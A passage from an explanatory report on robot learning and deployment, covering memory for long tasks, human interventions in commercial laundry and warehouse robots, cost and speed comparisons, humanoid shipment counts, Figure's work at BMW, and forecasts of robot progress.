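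Most of these trials started just before the difficult step, for example with the robot already holding the zip tie. Success was lower when the robot had to do the whole task, because it reached that step in less tidy positions. Because the success rates of the steps multiply, the other steps also limit how much improving one can help. If the earlier steps of the screw task succeeded 90 percent of the time, raising the last step from 20 to 65 percent would raise the whole task from 18 to about 59 percent, and even a perfect last step would raise it only to 90 percent.

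This method also needs people during training. Someone decides when the small networks take over from the VLA, marks each attempt, and can step in with corrections. The 15 minutes of data for the Ethernet cable took two hours to collect, mostly because of resets and other overhead.

### Memory for tasks of ten minutes or more

Robots sometimes fail at long tasks because they lack memory rather than skill. A robot washing dishes has to keep track of whether it has added soap and washed the back of the plate, but the current camera image may show neither. Most VLAs choose movements from that image alone, and DreamZero's visual memory covers only 6.6 seconds.

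Storing every image would be too slow, since a robot with several cameras produces thousands in ten minutes. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) gives π0.6 a memory system of the same name, which keeps recent events as video and older ones as text.

In the original training, the video memory held six images taken a second apart. After further training, it could hold up to 18 images covering 54 seconds. To save computation, most layers of the image encoder compare patches only within one image. Every fourth layer also compares each patch with the patch in the same position in earlier images. If each image has 1,000 patches, comparing every patch with every other across 18 images would take about 324 million comparisons, while this method takes about 18 million. The encoder then discards the old images and passes on only the description of the current one, which now contains information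 about what has changed.

The text memory is a running summary that the model rewrites as it works. After the robot puts away a plate and picks up a bowl, the summary might record both actions in one sentence. Once three bowls are in the cupboard, the model can replace three descriptions with a note that three bowls are there. To create training examples, Torne and colleagues had a language model write such summaries for recorded tasks and drop anything the robot would no longer need.

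Keeping a plain list of all past instructions worked much worse than keeping a summary. In the demonstrations, an instruction such as "pick up the bowl" usually appears once, because the operator succeeds the first time. A robot that misses the bowl twice ends up with the same instruction three times in its list, a pattern that is rare in its training data. This is another case of imitation drift, but it occurs in the robot's notes rather than in the position of its gripper. The summary avoids this problem by leaving out failed attempts.

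Torne and colleagues tested the system on jobs that required up to 15 minutes of memory. In one, the robot collected the ingredients and pans for a recipe in an unfamiliar kitchen and closed the cupboards afterward. In another, it put food away, wiped the counters and washed the dishes. Memory substantially raised the success rate on both, and removing either the video or the text made the results worse. Without video, the robot could keep wiping the same surface indefinitely. Each policy had only ten trials per task or recipe, so the finer comparisons are uncertain.

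Smaller tests measured the effect of memory more directly. When a person hid an object in one of four drawers, a robot without memory opened the right drawer 25 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

Memory also makes second attempts more useful. A robot without it may repeat a failed grasp exactly. The team trained the model on recordings of failed attempts followed by the operator's correction, and kept the failures in the video memory. The robot then learned to lower its gripper after missing a chopstick, or to pull a fridge door from the other side when it would not open. This raises *c* in the earlier formula, the share of mistakes that the robot repairs. The memory lasts for only one task, so the robot would have to work out how to open the same fridge again in a later task.

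### Interventions in commercial work

Companies can put a robot to work before it is fully reliable if people help it when it gets stuck. Weave Robotics sells Isaac 0, a stationary laundry-folding robot, for about $8,000 (Jungco, 2026, *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*). New Atlas reports that the robot takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load. At launch it could fold T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops on its own but needed a remote operator for trousers, underwear and pillowcases.

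Weave also tested π0.6 in a San Francisco laundromat and described the results in a post published by Physical Intelligence (2026). As in the Recap experiments, data from the job itself helped. When the model's pretraining included Weave's own data, interventions per full load fell by 50 percent, and cases in which the robot missed two or more grasps in a row fell by 42 percent.

The time saved by halving the number of interventions depends on how long each one takes. RobotDyn's *Weave Robotics’ Isaac 0* gives a figure of 5 to 10 seconds. If a load of laundry needed ten interventions, an operator would steer the robot for 50 to 100 seconds, and halving the number would save 25 to 50 seconds. Keeping someone ready to respond may take more staff time than the interventions themselves.

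Ultra, which makes robots that pack online orders, reports in the same post that π0.6 ran a robot for a full shift in a customer's warehouse at 96.4 percent autonomy. If that figure is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could then look after at most 27 such robots, and fewer in practice, because several would sometimes get stuck at once. Weave and Ultra both sell the robots they describe, and one shift is weak evidence of how a robot would perform in a bad week.

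### When a robot is worth using

Success rate, speed and supervision affect one another, so a robot can look good on one and still be useless. A rough formula combines them:

cost per finished job = ( *r* × *t* + *w* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *L* ) / *s*

Here *r* is the robot's hourly cost and *t* is the number of hours an attempt takes. The supervisor earns *w* an hour and spends *h* hours on each attempt. The success rate is *s*, and *L* is the average damage per failure. Dividing by *s* accounts for repeating failed attempts.

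Suppose a hypothetical laundry robot costs $2 an hour and takes an hour per load. It succeeds 95 percent of the time, and each failure does $1 of damage. If it needs 100 seconds of help per load from an operator who earns $20 an hour, each finished load costs about $2.70. A person on the same wage who folds the load in half an hour costs $10, so the robot is much cheaper even though it takes twice as long. But if someone has to watch the robot for the whole hour, each finished load costs about $23, more than twice as much as having the person fold it.

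Physical Intelligence emphasises throughput, which doesn't account for the damage that failures cause. A robot that makes an attempt every 100 seconds and succeeds 80 percent of the time finishes about 29 jobs an hour. One that takes 180 seconds and succeeds 95 percent of the time finishes 19. But the faster robot fails about seven times an hour, and the slower one fails once. The extra failures hardly matter if the robot can refold a crooked towel, but they matter a great deal if it breaks plates.

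For dangerous work, *L* can outweigh everything else. A 99.9 percent success rate would be excellent for folding towels but unacceptable for carrying hot oil past a child. If one job in 1,000 caused a $10,000 accident, accidents would add an average of $10 to the cost of each job, as much as paying the person to fold the laundry.

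## How fast the gap is closing

A laundry robot may cost more than it saves today but pay for itself three years from now, so how fast robots improve matters as well as what they can do now. Evidence about the rate of improvement comes from repeated tests, first demonstrations, commercial use and forecasts. All four suggest rapid progress, but they measure different things.

### What each kind of evidence can show

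The most direct way to measure progress is to test a new policy and an old one on the same tasks with the same robot, so that any difference beyond chance comes from the policy. Such tests are rare because physical trials are expensive. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments such as RoboArena, which need fewer trials to rank policies. But a tournament measures progress over time only if older policies stay in it. It also relies on honest participants. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. That would distort the ranking if teams were more likely to drop evaluations that were going badly for their own policy.

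*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford University's latest AI Index found robots failing at about 88 percent of household tasks. A single figure can't show how fast robots are improving. To measure that, someone would have to run the same tasks again a year later.

A first demonstration shows that a robot could do a task by a certain date, but seldom how many attempts it took. A product may still be far off, even when an outsider sets the tasks and a robot completes most of them within months, as happened with Benjie Holson's Humanoid Olympics. Holson told Scientific American that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

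Commercial use shows that somebody will pay for a robot, although the buyer may want it for research or entertainment. It also depends on price, so it can lag well behind ability. Of the four, only forecasts deal directly with the future, but they are opinions and depend heavily on how the question defines success.

### Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks

In February 2026, Epoch AI published *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot autonomy that draws on demonstrations and commercial use. Rivière and Denain (2026) defined 14 tasks and rated the best robot they could find for each, whatever its shape. They excluded robots that follow a script or that a person steers, which rules out most industrial robots now in use.

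| Rating | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | assemble IKEA furniture | cook simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the lab | connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys | water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish | |
| Validated in the lab | sort packages on a conveyor | fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | |
| Pilot use | | | carry a person through a building; deliver food |
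| Production use | pick and place varied items | | inspect things underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached real customers, but none of the six household tasks had. Rivière and Denain explain that small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Picking items in a warehouse is the exception among the handling tasks, because the owner can design the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows goods ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated that such robots are more than 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent.

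The review identifies transfer, its word for generalisation to new objects, places and tasks, as the main bottleneck. In most demonstrations, developers had fine-tuned the robot for one task in one setting. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Such a robot can work in a factory if the products and fixtures stay the same. But a purpose-built machine will usually do a single fixed job better, so a general robot is worth having mainly if its skills transfer. Homes require transfer because people buy new pans and move the furniture. Laundry folding and tidying had the best evidence of transfer to unfamiliar homes, but nobody had tested even these tasks with harder variations such as an unfamiliar appliance.

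Each rating describes the best machine for that task, so the ratings together overstate what any one robot can do. Warehouse arms do one of the two tasks in production use and small submarines do the other, and neither machine could do both.

Two later results provide some of the evidence that the review found missing, but neither clearly changes a rating. Figure tested transfer directly by trying Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes, but its 56 percent success rate is low for a product. GR00T 2 plugged in network cables in 19 of 20 attempts, but plugging cables into a switch is easier than routing them through a cramped PC case. The review's task definitions are specific enough for someone to repeat it in a later year, which would provide one of the few like-for-like measures of progress across many tasks.

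### How much slower robots are

Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. They don't consider this the main obstacle to deployment, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But the longer hours make up for the slower speed only near the faster end of their range. At 20 hours a day, a robot works 140 hours a week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so it matches the employee's output if it is 3.5 times slower. A robot that is 10 times slower does about a third of the employee's work.

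Robots' speed relative to people varies greatly by task. Figure's humanoid took about four times as long as an average worker to sort packages. Physical Intelligence's robots took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, and about twenty times as long with an inside-out T-shirt. In a home the delay often doesn't matter, since the owner can do something else while the robot works.

DYNA Robotics has some of the best evidence that robots can work for long periods. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a 99.4 percent success rate. Rivière and Denain put its speed at about 60 percent of a person's. But the robot averaged about 102 seconds per napkin, so a person would have to take about a minute for that to be right. The company's robots later folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Those clients supplied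 simple, uniform items, which avoids most of the transfer problem.

### Humanoid shipments and their uses

Companies are selling many more humanoids than a year ago, although the counts differ. The International Federation of Robotics put 2025 sales at about 7,000, excluding consumer and military models (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua put shipments by Chinese makers alone at 14,400 that year (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*).

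Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ just as much. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments, according to Hindustan Times, and IDC counted nearly 25,000, about 78 percent of them in China, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Counterpoint Research count of more than 22,000 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. All three research firms report growth, at rates that imply shipments were between 3.7 and 5.3 times those of a year earlier.

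Counterpoint later reported that more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months (ITHome, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026). For comparison, companies installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024.

Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses now account for more than 70 percent of shipments. Commercial uses include greeting visitors, so not all of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to theme parks, tourist sites, shops and reception desks. AgiBot, the largest supplier, expects to have about 1,000 robots at Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year. Unitree's buyers mostly want robots for research, education or entertainment. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive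 work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies gathering training data.

Some robots do handle goods commercially. Galbot's robots have moved from a pilot to daily operation in pharmacies, and UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment target for factory humanoids to 5,000. But Counterpoint still describes manufacturing and warehouse use as proof of concept and expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027. The shipment figures are therefore good evidence that companies can build humanoids in quantity, but much weaker evidence that the robots can do workers' jobs.

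### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure's work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, shows how far a company's description can exceed the actual deployment. In February 2025 Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, wrote that the company had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations". When Fortune (2025) asked BMW, a spokesman said that only one robot worked there at a time, outside production hours. By March the single robot was working during production hours, according to EVXL's *Figure AI’s Humanoid Robots at BMW* (2025).

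The deployment grew into regular work. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. The robot placed three parts at a time on a fixture, each to within 5 millimetres. A conventional six-axis robot then did the welding, according to Assembly Magazine. Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months and BMW says ten, but 1,250 hours is only 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot.

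Figure set targets of 84 seconds per cycle, correct placement in more than 99 percent of cycles, and no human interventions. It hasn't published the results. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours works out to 30,000 cycles averaging 150 seconds each. The robot may have spent part of that time waiting for the production line, so the average doesn't prove that it missed the 84-second target.

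BMW was satisfied enough to continue. In June 2026 BMW Group (2026) announced that Figure 03, the next model, would take unsorted components from large containers and arrange them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. This job is more varied than loading the same panels, so it will test transfer better. The investment research firm Sacra says 40 of the robots are at the plant, but BMW's announcement gives no number. Bieller says carmakers generally have single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants.

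### Home robots and remote operators

Sales of home robots can reflect the ability of remote operators as much as that of the robots. At launch, Weave's Isaac 0 needed a person to control it when folding trousers and pillowcases. 1X offers its Neo humanoid for $20,000, or $500 a month, and has shown it watering plants, but Rivière and Denain think the demonstration was probably not autonomous. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, with people operating them remotely in many unusual cases.

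To measure progress towards autonomy, a company would have to publish how much operator time each hour of robot work requires, and whether that amount is falling.

### Battery life, price, repair and safety

A robot with a good policy must still run long enough and cheaply enough to be worth having. Sacra gives Figure 03 a battery life of five hours, so it would need a battery swap or a long recharge to work a ten-hour shift like those at BMW. Rivière and Denain put the limit for the best four-legged robots at about two hours. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle with slopes and rough ground.

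Rivière and Denain list Unitree's G1 humanoid at $13,500 and Figure's at $130,000, while Sacra reports that Figure charges about $1,000 a month per robot. At that rate, Figure would need nearly 11 years to collect $130,000 in rent, so either the robot costs much less than that to build or Figure is betting that its costs will fall. A customer who runs the robot ten hours a day, 21 days a month, pays about $4.80 an hour. If the robot takes four times as long as a worker, work that takes a person an hour costs about $19, before any supervision.

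Rivière and Denain suggest that a household robot priced at around $20,000 could find a large market if it did laundry and cleaning with more than 90 percent reliability. An average cleaning visit in the United States costs $175, so a robot that replaced a weekly visit would pay for itself in a little over two years if it didn't need expensive repairs.

Little is known about how often humanoids need repair. Figure reports few hardware failures at BMW but doesn't say how many. The forearm failed most often, because it packs three degrees of freedom, electronics and heat into a small space. In Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. A software update can't fix such a fault, and a new design reaches customers only with the next machine.

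Robots that balance are particularly hard to make safe. Factory arms usually have an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing humanoid falls over without power. A 61-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases about 480 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from nearly five metres. Staying upright is risky too, because the robot may have to swing a leg out very fast to catch itself. Safety standards that treat a stopped machine as safe therefore don't suit such robots. Holson thinks the industry plans to make humanoids so valuable that society creates a new safety class for them, as it did for cars. He prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head. In Leipzig, BMW is testing a robot of this type, Hexagon's AEON, which has a humanlike upper body but moves on wheels, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026).

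### Survey milestones and earlier forecasts

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about when machines will reach particular milestones. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, as the largest survey of its kind. The surveys' physical milestones include folding laundry, assembling Lego, and racing people over 5 kilometres. Robots have made very uneven progress on these three.

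Robots are now fast enough to win a 5-kilometre race. At the pace Honor's robot kept up for a half-marathon in April 2026, it would finish in just under 12 minutes. Joshua Cheptegei took 12 minutes 35 seconds when he set the world record on a track in 2020.

Whether robots can fold laundry depends on the standard. After practice, Physical Intelligence's robot folded T-shirts and shorts with over 90 percent success, which is enough if the standard is only a folded shirt. But robots still take about five times as long as people to fold simple items such as towels, so they would not meet a standard that required the speed and range of a shop assistant.

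The nearest result to building a Lego set comes from GR00T 2, which assembled each of three toys in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts. Nvidia had prepared the system for those toys, whereas a person can open an unfamiliar set and follow the instructions. Furniture assembly, which also requires a robot to carry out a long plan with varied parts, received the lowest rating in Epoch's review. Robots are reaching these milestones in an order that fits the evidence from simulation, where legs were easier to train than hands.

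Recent shipment forecasts are easier to check. In mid-2026 Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of that year's shipments in China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). If China's share of Counterpoint's nine-month total was 78 percent, as in IDC's half-year figures, shipments there had already passed 28,000 by the end of September. Other forecasts look too high. Bank of America expected 90,000 shipments worldwide in 2026, which would require about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times the third-quarter number. Smart Analytics Global's forecast of nearly 60,000 would require about 22,000 in the last quarter.

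### Current forecasts and what they include

Forecasts of general AI often leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting contests, in 2047. The definition requires AI to outperform highly skilled professionals, but only in mainly non-physical occupations. The experts also give a 50 percent chance that by 2030 AI will complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person eight hours. None of these forecasts requires robots that can do physical chores such as loading a dishwasher.

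Metaculus's question about the first general AI system includes a physical task, assembling a model car. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey estimated when unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task, including manual work. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But they gave a 50 percent chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that the wording influenced the answers as much as respondents' views of the technology did. The survey took place in October 2023, before π0 and most of the other robot models that now lead the field.

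People who work on robots give narrower, more useful estimates. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. Rodney Brooks expects a profitable, dexterous humanoid to take more than ten years. The two forecasts are compatible, because Holson's robot could have wheels and "at least six" sets no upper limit. Bank of America expects humanoid shipments of 1.2 million by 2030. If that is an annual figure, shipments would have to nearly double every year from its 2026 estimate, but that growth would be little evidence of ability if most of the robots were still used to greet visitors.

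### Whether progress in digital AI carries over

Some people expect robots to improve much faster soon because language models have improved quickly. They argue that better reasoning should help robots choose what to do, AI that writes code should speed up the development of simulators and training software, and AI that does research should find better methods than people have found.

Direct evidence for the reasoning part comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. It had language models supervise VLAs by judging their proposed movements. Newer models were better at recognising when a movement would fail and less likely to approve every movement. On tasks that a VLA could not do alone, the strongest models already improved the results. On other tasks, the combined system still did worse than the VLA alone, although the best supervisors eliminated most of the shortfall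 seen with earlier models. Anthropic has little reason to understate what language models can do, so its report of this limitation is credible.

These results fit those of GR00T 2, which succeeded much more often when a reasoning model chose the object and the place. Language models also made more progress than VLAs in many of RoboColosseum's comparisons, though neither did well. Reasoning helps much more when a robot chooses the wrong action than when it carries out the right one badly. Holson makes the same distinction about making tea, saying that putting the steps in order is easy and the challenge is to pick up the teapot and fill it. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute behind the AI Index, says digital AI may also help through video generators, which are beginning to learn how the physical world works. It describes the move into physical spaces as still early.

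The parts of the argument about code and research depend on how much of a robotics project AI can speed up. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the overall gain:

overall speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − *f*) + *f* / *k* )

Here *f* is the share of the project's time spent on work AI can speed up, and *k* is how many times faster that work becomes. If half the time goes into software and analysis, and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times faster. Even if software and analysis took no time at all, the project would only go twice as fast, because the physical trials would still take as long as before. If software and analysis took 90 percent of the time, the same tenfold speedup would make the project more than five times faster.

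*f* probably differs between legs and hands. Nvidia trained SONIC's whole-body control almost entirely in simulation, so faster computers and better code can speed up most of the work. But practice with an Ethernet cable took two hours to produce 15 minutes of data, mostly because people had to reset the scene. Holson says each step towards generalisation seems to require about ten times as much data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months. On this evidence, progress in digital AI should carry over more slowly to dexterity, where robots are furthest behind.

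AI can also reduce the amount of physical work. Nvidia's ScaleEvals automated the setting and grading of tasks, and software from Liao and colleagues chose the most informative trials. Trials can run in parallel too. Checking a step 18,000 times at two minutes per attempt would keep one robot busy for 25 days, but a hundred robots could finish in six hours. The number of robots and the cost of running them then become the limit, which gives companies that ship thousands of machines an advantage.

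Manufacturing benefits more slowly from better software. AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, told Global Times that a laboratory prototype, a design fit for mass production, a supply chain and long-term maintenance are entirely separate challenges. AI could help design a better forearm, but someone still has to make it, test it until it breaks and change the production line. These delays mainly limit the number of capable robots. They limit what a single robot can do only where its body is the obstacle, as when Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.
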